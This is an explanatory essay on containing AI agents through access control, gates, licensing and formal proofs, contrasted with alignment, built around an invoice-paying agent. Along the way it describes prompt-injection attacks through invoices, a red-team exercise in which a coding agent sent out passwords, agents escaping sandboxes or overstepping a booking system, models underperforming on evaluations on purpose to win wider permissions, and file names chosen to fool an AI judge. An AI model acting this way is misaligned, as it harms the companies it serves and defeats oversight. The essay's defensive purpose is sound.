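# Containment and alignment: what access control and licensing can limit in an AI system, and what they cannot

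## Models, machines and permissions

Containment and alignment are two approaches to making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer. Containment limits the effects the system can have, whatever its aims, while alignment shapes those aims. The main tools of containment are access control, which enforces rules about who may use what, and licensing, which attaches conditions to a permission. Computer scientists developed much of the theory of access control in the 1970s for computers shared by many people. Companies now apply it to AI systems that pay bills, edit files and write to customers with little supervision. How well it works for these systems depends on what a model is, what it outputs and who controls the computer it runs on.

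### From weights to actions

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little over a huge body of text until the model predicts text well. Further training then shapes how the model answers. The finished weights are ordinary computer files, which people can copy, steal or publish. In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 model, about one trillion numbers, on a public download site (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

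A model's weights do nothing until someone runs the model, which means loading them into a computer's memory and calculating with them. Software turns the input text, called the prompt, into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each piece of text that could come next. It picks one piece, appends it and calculates again until the answer is complete. Running a large model takes expensive hardware but no great skill. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a page from the computer rental company Vultr, gives a single command that starts a model of 675 billion weights and spreads it over eight processors. The model's developer has no part in the calculation and need not know about it. The operator is whoever controls the hardware, which may be the developer, a customer with its own servers, a thief or a state.

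The model's output is text. The specification of another 2026 model, NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, gives the output type as text and the format as a string, which is a sequence of characters. A string cannot move money by itself, but the model becomes an agent when somebody wraps a second program around it, the harness, which reads the output and acts on certain patterns in it. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for requesting one. When the output contains a well-formed request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the output is a final answer instead of another request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, wrote with five others from allied countries, lists outside data sources, memory and planning workflows alongside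 tools as parts of the system around the model.

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive by e-mail, and the harness passes each one to the model with an instruction to compare it with the company's purchase orders and to pay if the two match. The model might then output a line saying to pay 4,000 euros to supplier 312 on Friday. The harness reads this line and, using a password the company gave it, sends an order to the bank. Because the model only produces text, the company can add a check between that text and the payment.

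### Subjects, resources and the gate

In access control, a subject is a party that asks for something, such as a person or a program, and a resource is what it asks for, such as a file or a bank connection. Older texts call a resource an "object". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is different from permission to change it.

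The tutorial's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. It limits him because his job does not require the list, not because it suspects him of anything.

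Three years earlier a panel working for the US Air Force had suggested writing such rules as a matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presents this as a way to see at a glance who may do what. For the invoice-paying company the matrix could look like this:

| Subject | Invoices and purchase orders | Supplier list with bank details | Payments |
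| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts clerk | read, add | read | propose |
| Finance manager | read | read, change | approve any amount |
| Agent | read | read | pay listed suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each time and 20,000 a day |

The agent's row follows the principle of least privilege. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* states that every program and person should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The agent has to read bank details to pay invoices, but it never has to change them. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. More recently, the companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document with contributors from universities, government and industry, lists it first among ten principles.

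Least privilege is harder to follow than to state. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent broad read access because that is quick, later wants it to repair the problems it finds, grants more access than the repairs need, and seldom reviews the decision. Agents also pose a difficulty that conventional programs do not. A programmer fixes the steps of a conventional program and can therefore list what it will touch. With an agent, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, and different routes to the same goal require different permissions. To resolve an invoice that does not match its purchase order, an agent might need to search the contract archive or message the supplier. The company has to decide beforehand whether to allow either, so it must partly guess the smallest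 sufficient set of permissions.

A matrix on its own stops nothing. Some mechanism has to compare each request with it. Anderson's panel gave the idea of such a mechanism the name reference monitor: every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program passes a check against the list of what its user may do. For an agent, the component that does this job is the gate, which every action must pass and which allows or refuses it. Anderson sets three requirements:

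- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and people have to trust it accordingly.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two.

The study shows that a commercial system of its day failed these demanding conditions. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the reference monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too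 many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles that matters for a gate is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* defends this by comparing how the two designs fail. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually leads to a wrongful refusal, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

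*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a gate works in an agent's loop. Let *s* be the part of the current state that the rules depend on, and let *t* be the model's latest request. The gate holds *t* and computes the state that would follow if it were executed, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ describes what each tool does. It then applies the policy Π to *s′*. If Π(*s′*) is "block", the gate drops the request, leaves the state at *s* and returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else. Otherwise the harness executes the request and *s′* becomes the new state. Suppose the invoice agent has paid out 18,000 euros today and requests a payment of 4,000. The request is below the limit for a single payment, so a gate with no record of the state would allow it, but this gate blocks it because the daily total in *s′* would be 22,000, which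 is over the daily limit.

A rule written into the prompt, such as "never pay more than 20,000 euros a day", cannot serve as a gate, although it influences the model's output and many people rely on it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it is supposed to control, so the data can override it, however careful the wording or the training. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Relying on the model to enforce the rule also fails Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can yet test a trillion weights completely, and using a second model as the gate fails for the same reason.

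### Four parties

*How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI developer Anthropic, sorts the security risks of the company's own agents by source: the user, the model and outside attackers. Containment in general also has to account for a fourth party, the operator. Anthropic presumably leaves the operator out because it was writing as the party that sets the limits.

The user, in this example an accounts clerk, may be careless or dishonest. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software updates and, for that purpose, has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions cover the deletion, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. Security engineers call a program whose permissions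 are misused in this way a "confused deputy". At the invoice company, the clerk could ask the agent to pay a bill and also to update the account number of supplier 312. If the agent may change bank details, then in effect every clerk who can type to it may change them too. Under the matrix above, the agent may not change bank details, and the gate refuses the update.

An attacker without an account at the company can still reach its agent by sending an invoice, because the agent reads whatever suppliers send. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a legitimate-looking invoice that carries a hidden instruction to replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice's text as one stream. *A2AS* includes two kinds of countermeasures. Marking the invoice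 as untrusted, or telling the model to be wary of it, makes the attack less likely to succeed. Making the agent read-only, or requiring a person to confirm any bank account, prevents the model from completing the transfer on its own.

Sometimes the model itself has to be restricted, because it does harm that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a press report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have broken out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, in order to finish a task. Neither case requires ill will. An invoice agent told to clear all overdue bills by the end of the month might find that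 one supplier is missing from the approved list and ask for it to be added.

The gate blocks that request too, using the same matrix entry that blocked the clerk and the forged invoice. The agent may read the supplier list but may not change it. The check does not depend on where the request came from. This is the main attraction of a hard limit, and Anthropic illustrates it with passwords. A password that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from there, whichever of the three is behind the attempt.

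The operator, however, can change the restrictions. Suppose the company has downloaded the weights and runs the model, the harness and the gate on its own server. Its system administrator can raise the daily limit, replace the gate with a program that allows everything, or start the model with no gate at all. This is not a defect if the limits are the company's own and the administrator is honest. It is a defect if somebody else wants to restrict the company, such as a government or a developer who does not want its model to forge invoices. The original theory does not solve this problem. Anderson says that the reference monitor presupposes adequate physical security and lists this among the things the concept does not cover. "Tamper-proof" meant that programs on the machine could not tamper with the monitor, assuming that the machine was physically secure and its owner wanted the rules enforced.

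If the company instead rents a model and sends its invoices to the developer's servers, the developer is the model's operator and can refuse requests or close the account. The company still controls the harness and the gate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months between the best closed models and the best ones with downloadable weights, so a company that dislikes a developer's limits can run a model that is nearly as good itself.

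A limit may therefore work against one party and fail against another, even among the first three. Anthropic reports that single attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent sent the employee's passwords to an outside address. The tests differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Anthropic's explanation would account for such a gap: defences inside the model are meant to detect instructions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instructions. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft in all 25 runs, though it would not stop an administrator with the right to switch it off.

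## What separates containment from alignment

Blocking outgoing traffic has the same result for any model, whereas training a model to resist malicious prompts helps only as far as the training worked. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this difference to sort the ways builders could make such a machine serve their wishes into two groups. Capability control means avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what the AI can do, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant pages. Motivation selection means influencing what the AI wants to do, as EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines it.

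Capability control includes boxing, which limits the machine's contact with the outside world, and stunting, which limits its abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires are tests that shut the machine down if it crosses a boundary. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Motivation selection ranges from writing down the machine's goals in full to taking a mind whose goals are already decent and making it more intelligent. According to the reading group's summary, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to help only temporarily, because somebody less careful may meanwhile build an AI without them. The summary also acknowledges that people might get useful work out of a restricted AI whose aims they distrust. Mathematical proofs are a good example, since a simple program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

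Incentive methods fit badly in Bostrom's first group. A commenter in the reading group remarked that these methods leave the AI's goal unchanged but change the world so that different actions achieve it. But a reward restrains only a system that wants it. Incentives are therefore not containment, which has to work whatever the system's aims are.

More recently, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguished control over an AI's motivations from control over its options. In an online comment, Carlsmith connected this distinction to the usual terms, saying that control secures good outcomes by influencing "the options available to the AI" and alignment does so by influencing which of those options the AI is motivated to pursue. "Option" is a better word than "capability" for what containment limits, because a model in a sandbox can write a computer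 virus just as well as a model outside one, but the sandbox keeps the virus from spreading.

### Two claims

Containment and alignment can both be stated precisely as claims about a model and its surroundings. Let *G* be everything around the model, including the harness, the gate and the passwords they hold. Let *m* be a model and *x* a situation, meaning all the input the model receives. Let *E*(*G*, *m*, *x*) be the effects on the world of running *m* inside *G* in situation *x*.

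A containment claim specifies a set *P* of permitted effects. It holds if the effects *E*(*G*, *m*, *x*) stay within *P* for every situation *x* and every model *m* that could be placed behind the gate *G*.

An alignment claim concerns one model, *m*₀, and the situations it will meet. In each situation *x*, the model has a set of options *O*(*x*), and only some of these, *C*(*x*), are acceptable. The claim holds if *m*₀ always chooses from *C*(*x*) even though it could choose any option in *O*(*x*). If the definition didn't require unacceptable options to be available, a model that had none would count as aligned whatever its aims.

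Containment and alignment claims require different evidence. An engineer can check a containment claim by studying *G* without examining the model, and she can prove the claim if the gate is simple enough. To check an alignment claim, she has to study *m*₀, which nobody yet knows how to do thoroughly, and foresee the situations in which it will be used. A program can test whether an effect is in *P* because somebody fixed *P* in advance, but *C*(*x*) changes with the situation, and deciding what belongs in it often takes judgement. Under the invoice company's rules, a payment of 4,000 euros to a listed supplier is within *P* whether or not the goods arrived, but it is within *C*(*x*) only if they did.

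What counts as "acceptable" also depends on who decides. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that a system perfectly aligned with its developer would remain controllable, but that good enough safety measures might also control an unaligned one. The paper also warns that alignment with the developer may leave users with less control. For example, an invoice agent that follows its developer's wishes could decline an instruction that the company using it is entitled to give.

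The economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model this distinction mathematically in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They describe an AI agent by its preferences, which they call its alignment, and by its feasible actions and information, which they call its capability. In their simplest examples, the right action is a number θ, but the AI prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If the AI takes action *a*, the human's loss is (*a* − θ)².

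Suppose the invoice agent should pay a supplier 4,000 euros. With a bias of 300 euros, it pays 4,300. With a bias of 30,000, it would try to pay 34,000, but the gate refuses any single payment above 5,000, so this payment can be at most 1,000 too high. An alignment claim limits *b*, while a containment claim limits only *a*.

The bound on *a* creates extra work even when the agent has no bias, because a correct invoice for 7,000 euros still has to go to the finance manager. The gate also cannot make the agent pay anybody. A model that never outputs a payment request satisfies the containment claim, but the suppliers don't get paid. Containment can only rule out bad effects, so a company that wants work done still needs a model that mostly does what it should.

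### Replacing the model with the worst one

A containment guarantee must hold for every model, including the worst one that fits the same interface. That model takes in the same text and outputs whatever string does the most harm. Any guarantee that would still hold with it in place is containment, and the rest depend on the model actually used. At the invoice company, the daily limit would still hold and the supplier list would stay unchanged, but nothing would ensure that payments match purchase orders or keep the model from following instructions hidden in an invoice.

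Such a model is also as capable as a model can be, so it would find any hole in its sandbox. Most safeguards can't be guaranteed to withstand that, and researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice against highly capable systems. A narrower test keeps the model's abilities as they are and assumes only that its aims are the worst possible. In the terms of Bergemann and colleagues, it holds the feasible actions and the information fixed and varies the preferences. The model's abilities have to include everything that prompting or further training could bring out of the weights, whether or not the model normally shows it.

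The table applies both tests to nine common safeguards. An output classifier is a second model that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or the customer places before the user's text. In refusal training, a developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests. Unlearning is further training meant to delete particular knowledge, and filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before training begins.

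| Safeguard | What remains with the worst model of any ability | What remains with the same abilities and the worst aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Effects stay inside only if the sandbox has no flaw | Effects stay inside unless the model can find a flaw |
| Spending cap in the gate | Payments stay within 20,000 euros a day | The same |
| Human approval | No payment without a person's consent, which the model may win by deceit | The same, within the model's power to deceive |
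| Output classifier | Outputs that the classifier recognises stay blocked | The same, and gaps that the model cannot find do no harm |
| System prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refusal training | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unlearning | Nothing | The model still lacks what the training truly deleted |
| Filtered training data | Nothing | The model still lacks what it never learned and cannot work out |
| Terms of service | Nothing in the machine, though the provider may close the account or sue | The same |

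The spending cap works so well because it requires only arithmetic on a number that the gate itself records. An output classifier is harder to categorize. It looks like containment because it sits outside the model and blocks what it flags regardless of the model's aims. It is a real barrier, but it is also a trained model. Nobody can list everything it would miss, and its strength can only be estimated from tests. Suppose a classifier catches 99 of every 100 harmful outputs in a developer's test. That rate describes only the test outputs, which particular people or models wrote. It does not carry over to a new model, which will produce different outputs and, in the worst case, only ones that the classifier misses.

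The value of human approval depends on what the person sees. If the finance manager compares the bank order itself with the original invoice and purchase order, the model has no influence over the evidence. If she instead approves the order based on a summary the model wrote, her decision is only as good as that summary. A company could describe both arrangements as "human in the loop" in its documents, but the worst-model test distinguishes them.

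Terms of service set rules for the user. A clause against forging invoices doesn't limit what the model can do or shape its aims, and a dishonest clerk can break it at any time. It may still deter the clerk, as the incentives Bostrom describes deter an AI that has something to lose.

### Hidden or gone

The two tests give different results for unlearning and filtered data. Both measures act through the model's weights, so their effect is lost when another model replaces it. But they do not depend on the model's aims, so a model that has never learned how to culture a virus cannot explain it to anybody, however malicious the model or the person asking. These measures are containment in the broad sense, because they limit the model's effects by means other than its values. Evidence that they work, however, has to come from the weights, which are much harder to inspect than a gate.

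It also has to show that the knowledge is gone. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppression, which hides a capability, from removal, which erases it. Refusal training mostly suppresses, because the model learns to refuse a certain kind of question while the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the weights. Training on human ratings of the model's answers, they argue, suppresses at best. So does steering, in which a program alters the numbers passing through the model as it runs, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

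Unlearning aims to remove a whole capability, including parts that the training examples did not cover. The developer trains the model with a "forget set" of examples to lose and a "retain set" of examples to keep. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned material came back, sometimes by accident. Filtering the training data can more credibly be called removal, but the developer has to find almost every document that contributes to the capability, and how to identify those documents is an open research problem. Unlearning can often work with a small number of well-chosen examples.

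Even perfect filtering of documents may not remove a capability, because a model might reconstruct a dangerous method from harmless facts and general reasoning. Filtering may also remove facts that have good uses. Vaccine developers, for example, need virology as much as anyone planning an attack does.

Tests cannot easily settle whether a capability is gone, because a model that fails to show it may not have received the right prompt. Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into their theory by assuming that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one. In one application, a designer evaluates an AI and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are also less biased, she can do as well as if she had known the AI's capability and bias from the start. If more capable models are more biased, evaluation doesn't help her, and the best she can do is set the same permissions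 for every model, because a strong and badly biased model could do poorly on purpose to get the wider permissions meant for weak and well-behaved ones. In that case, the best available limit is one that ignores test results, as a containment claim does.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues use the distinction to criticise developers for treating capability control as an implicit part of alignment rather than as a goal of its own. They use "capability control" to mean inhibiting or erasing particular capacities so that nobody can bring them out, in ordinary use or under attack.

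The paper's main argument concerns context. An aligned model should respond to its situation, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. A hard limit applies whatever the context, so reframing the request doesn't help them. For example, the paper would rule out detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal in every context. A second, practical argument is that a developer who regards capability control as a by-product of alignment will tend to look for it only in training and neglect the other places where it could act.

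The paper sorts these places into three layers. The data layer covers what the model learns from, which may be a large filtered collection, a small, carefully selected one, or text generated for the purpose. The learning layer covers changes to the weights or to the numbers inside the running model, such as refusal training and unlearning. The system layer surrounds the finished model with system prompts, classifiers, monitors that read its written reasoning, and information-flow control. Information-flow control labels each input by how much the company trusts it and computes a label for the output. A gate could then block access to a bank account whenever the request derives from an untrusted e-mail. The paper recommends using all three layers because each has its own weakness.

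Methods in the same layer can get different results on the worst-model test. Information-flow control can pass if the labels are right and the gate enforces them, but a system prompt fails completely. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that prompts are easy to bypass but still count them as capability control, because they define the term by its goal. Containment is narrower, because its methods must also work without the model's cooperation.

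Hard limits also depend on context somewhat more than the argument suggests. A cap of 20,000 euros needs no interpretation, but a ban on guidance for enhancing pathogens requires somebody or something to decide whether a given paragraph is such guidance or a passage from a vaccine study. That judgement is made in the classifier or the choice of training documents instead of in the conversation. This helps in one way, because the user can no longer argue with whoever chose the documents, but it does not make the line between banned and permitted text any clearer.

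Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections to capability control. The first is that a fully aligned model would keep its own dangerous capabilities in check, making capability control redundant. They reply that reliance on context leaves an opening for attackers and that security needs a backstop. This is convincing for existing models. It does not apply to a perfectly aligned model, which by definition would not fall for a disguised request, but nobody can currently show that a model is perfectly aligned. The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove a part without damaging the rest. They reply that even imperfect removal increases the resources needed to recover a capability, and that most attackers have limited resources.

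The "alignment tax" is the time, computing power and performance lost to safety training. The paper also conjectures that most of the lost performance comes from capability control and not from alignment proper, citing over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. This is weak evidence, because a model that refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller has misjudged the context, and the paper treats judging context as part of alignment. The refusal counts as performance lost to capability control only if refusal training is already classed as capability control. A better test would be to train copies of one model separately on each kind of safety data and compare their performance. The paper reports no such experiment, and it admits that current training makes the two effects hard to tell apart.

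The most obvious difficulty with distinguishing containment from alignment is that developers usually train for alignment and capability control at the same time, and many methods serve both. The same set of human ratings can make a model more helpful to an accountant and less willing to help a forger. No one can identify which of the model's weights hold its values and which hold its limits.

Researchers classify unlearning differently. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*, divide safety methods into internal ones, which change the model, and external ones, which place it inside a larger governed system. They group unlearning with alignment training as internal, because it affects what the model is likely to do rather than what the deployed system must do. Siddiqui and colleagues classify it as a form of capability control. The disagreement matches the split in the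 table, where unlearning fails if the model is replaced but can hold if the model's aims differ.

This mixture of methods is a reason to classify claims instead. A developer who has finished a round of safety training can make an alignment claim, for example that the model declines to forge invoices in the situations its users create. She can also claim that the model can no longer forge a convincing invoice. The same training run may support the first claim but not the second. To support the first, she needs realistic requests and a judgement on each answer, while the second requires determined attackers who try everything, including further training of the weights.

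Safeguards can be decided together even though claims about containment and alignment are kept separate. Bergemann and colleagues call alignment and control a joint design problem, because the best restrictions depend on what the designer believes about the AI's bias and how sure she is. If years of good service persuade the invoice company that its agent is reliable, the company may sensibly raise the daily limit from 20,000 to 40,000 euros. The alignment evidence justifies the change, but in the worst case the agent could now pay out twice as much in a day.

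## The blast-radius argument

The most that the invoice agent could wrongly pay out in a day is part of its blast radius, the term security engineers use for the most damage a component could do if it behaved as badly as its permissions allow. The case for containment is that people can fix this quantity in advance without knowing anything about the model's values. The argument has four premises:

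1. An AI system harms the world only through its effects.
2. Every effect passes through a gate.
3. The gate's policy excludes the serious harms.
4. The gate works the same way whatever the model wants.

Therefore the permissions fix the worst case, and the model's values do not.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies accept this conclusion when they write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

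The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. General reasoning can support the first and the fourth. The second and third depend on how engineers built a particular system, so they need testing against real cases.

### Harm by acting and by failing to act

The first premise is close to a definition. An effect is any change the running model causes outside its own calculation, including a bank order, a deleted file or a sentence that somebody reads. A model whose output reaches nobody and nothing can do little harm, however malicious it is. But this broad definition makes the second premise harder to satisfy. If misleading the finance manager counts as an effect, the gate has to cover the agent's messages to her as well as its payments.

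Inaction is the main exception, because access control cannot make the agent pay the electricity bill. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule can enforce only rules whose violation is detectable after a finite number of steps and can't be repaired by later ones. Access control is such a mechanism, so it cannot enforce a rule that the agent must eventually pay the bill. However long the agent has waited, it might still pay later. A 30-day deadline would make the failure detectable, but stopping the agent on day 31 would still leave the bill unpaid.

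The argument therefore covers only harm done by acting. If somebody notices, an agent that does nothing is no worse than no agent, so the company can plan for inaction as it would for a crashed server. An agent that reports unpaid bills as paid is worse than a crashed one. But that false report is an effect, and the company can guard against it by relying on the bank's records.

### A gate that ignores motives

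*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares a gate with a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. The invoice gate likewise responds the same way to an agent that wants to rob the company and an agent that has misplaced a decimal point. The comparison is imperfect because a capable model, unlike steam, might search for another way out. That is a reason to doubt the second premise, but it doesn't affect the fourth.

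The fourth premise fails if the model can rewrite the gate's rules, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance tells companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. It also fails if the gate's decision depends on something the model can make persuasive. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested one gate that makes a fixed comparison and another that makes a judgement.

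Their agents sign documents using a hardware keystore, a device that holds a secret key and never releases it. Someone who hijacks the agent cannot copy the key but can try to get the wrong document signed. To prevent this, before the agent reads anything, the operator computes a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of the document she wants signed. When the agent requests a signature, the gate hashes the submitted document and refuses the request if the two hashes differ.

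Sambrook and Sovio combined three ordinary signing tasks with four malicious instructions, which they hid in the material the agent read. Three of the instructions were to sign a different file, and the fourth was to read out the key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times per model, with and without the protections.

| Model | Successful attacks without the gate | Successful attacks with the gate |
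| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.6% (7 of 48) | 0% (0 of 48) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 0% (0 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.7% (8 of 48) | 0% (0 of 48) |

A document with the wrong hash cannot pass a working comparison, so the zeros in these trials mostly confirm that the researchers built the gate correctly. The attempts to steal the key failed because the protected system had no key file to read, whereas the unprotected one kept the key in an ordinary file. These mechanisms are better evidence than the count, since 0 successes in 144 trials is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%.

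The rates without the gate depend heavily on the set-up. Sambrook and Sovio instructed every model to follow all instructions from users and tools without refusing, so that the models' own caution would not hide the gate's contribution. Only one of 48 attacks succeeded against a fourth model, Minimax-M27, even with this instruction. They left that model out of their combined rate of 18.1%; including it would lower the rate to 14.1%. Safety training alone was nearly enough for Minimax-M27 in this test, but it was much less reliable for the others. Results also varied between runs of the same model, since gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting service.

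In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hash check with a language model judge. The judge was given the user's request to sign *contract.txt* and some details of the file the agent had submitted, including its name. When the substitute file was called *appendix_b.txt*, no attack succeeded in 60 trials. When it was called *contract_v2_final_approved.txt*, the judge blocked none of 60, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without a judge. The agent supplies the file name, so a hostile agent can choose one that gets past the judge, but it cannot influence a hash that the operator computed beforehand.

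The operator can do this only if she knows the document in advance. Otherwise the system asks a person, and the experiments do not show how well that works. In the attack trials nobody answered, and the system treated the silence as a refusal. In the harmless trials a program gave the approval. The researchers ran the attacks against a software imitation of the keystore and did not consider attackers who control the operating system.

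Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The invoice company could take both from its purchase orders, so a forged invoice could not change them. Bills without a fixed price would still need a spending limit or a person's approval.

### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney turned the argument into a theorem that a computer can check. They replaced the model with a "havoc oracle", a procedure with no content that may return any action, so the proof covers every model, as the worst-model test requires. The actions are typed, so each must be one of a fixed list of kinds and have fields of a set form. The invoice agent's list might contain Read(file) and Pay(supplier, amount), in which case text that fits neither form never becomes an action.

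Their gate, like the one that kept a daily total, is a machine that moves from a state *s* to a new state *s′* when it receives an action *a*, but each step also produces an event *e*. An event is something the gate does to the outside world, such as sending a bank order. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The boundary policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true if the step is permitted. For an agent that pays small bills, Π could require that any bank order in *e* be for at most 200 euros and go to an approved supplier, and that *s* show fewer than 50 payments so far that day.

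Checking such a policy directly on a real program is difficult, so Moon and Varshney use two machines. The specification is a short, idealised gate with policy Π₁. The implementation is a detailed description of the actual program, with policy Π₂. A refinement proof connects them by establishing three facts:

- The two machines start in matching states.
- Whenever their states match and the implementation takes a step on action *a*, the specification can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
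- If the specification's step satisfies Π₁, the implementation's step satisfies Π₂.

The theorem requires that the specification satisfy Π₁ at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and that the implementation refine the specification. If both conditions hold, then Π₂(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is true for every model and every step *i* of the implementation.

The proof starts with an arbitrary sequence of actions that a model might output. The implementation and the specification begin in matching states, and each step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the specification that keeps the states matched. The same actions therefore produce a complete run of the specification. Every run of the specification is safe, so each step of this one is safe, and by the third fact so is the corresponding step of the implementation. The proof does not depend on the model's training,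 aims or intelligence, which is the fourth premise stated exactly.

Applying the theorem to a deployed system requires the second premise, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity and assume rather than prove. Every outside effect available to the agent must go through the typed actions and correspond to an event in the description of the gate. The proof does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or problems caused by simultaneous requests. For example, if two requests arrive together after 49 payments, a carelessly built gate might count 49 earlier payments for each and approve both, letting a fifty-first payment through.

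The third premise also remains open, because a proof that a program follows its policy does not show that the policy forbids the right things. Moon and Varshney found an example in their own work. They had AI models write the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, a very small harness with four kinds of action, and checked them with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For one agent that read documents, a specification required every recorded tool call to be on an approved list. But the agent's reads were recorded separately, so the record of tool calls was always empty and the rule was trivially true. The specification passed every check, although that rule did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

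### Short menus and open command lines

The strength of the guarantee depends on the list of actions. With Pay(supplier, amount), the gate can check both fields, and the agent has no way to express a change to a supplier's bank details. Suppose the list also contains Run(command), which passes any text to the computer's command line. Programming agents often have an action like this because it is useful. A single command can delete files, send e-mail, or download and start another program.

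The theorem still holds for such a gate, but it guarantees very little. The policy would have to work out what a command will do from its text, and no general method can do this for arbitrary programs. If the policy allows every command, the proof still holds but excludes nothing. Any remaining protection comes from limits on the command line itself, such as a sandbox. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that devise their own plans. A proof that no possible plan leads to an unsafe state may be intractable, or may succeed only because it is empty. The paper proposes monitoring the agent as it runs instead, and intervening when a violation is imminent.

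A short list also makes the agent less useful. PocketFlow's list has four kinds, far fewer than a general office assistant would need. Moon and Varshney regard lists with dozens of kinds as the real engineering test of their method.

### The worst case in euros

Suppose the invoice company sets up a second agent for small bills. The gate allows it 50 payments a day of at most 200 euros each, and only to approved payees. A bookkeeper reads the gate's log every three days and can suspend the agent. In the worst case the agent starts making wrong payments immediately after she has read the log, and every payment is for the full amount:

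50 payments × 200 euros × 3 days = 30,000 euros

The three days matter as much as the other two numbers, because without the bookkeeper the gate would limit the loss per day but not the total. The limit on the total also holds only if she recognises the wrong payments the first time she sees them and the agent cannot alter the log.

| Change | Most the company can pay out wrongly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30,000 euros |
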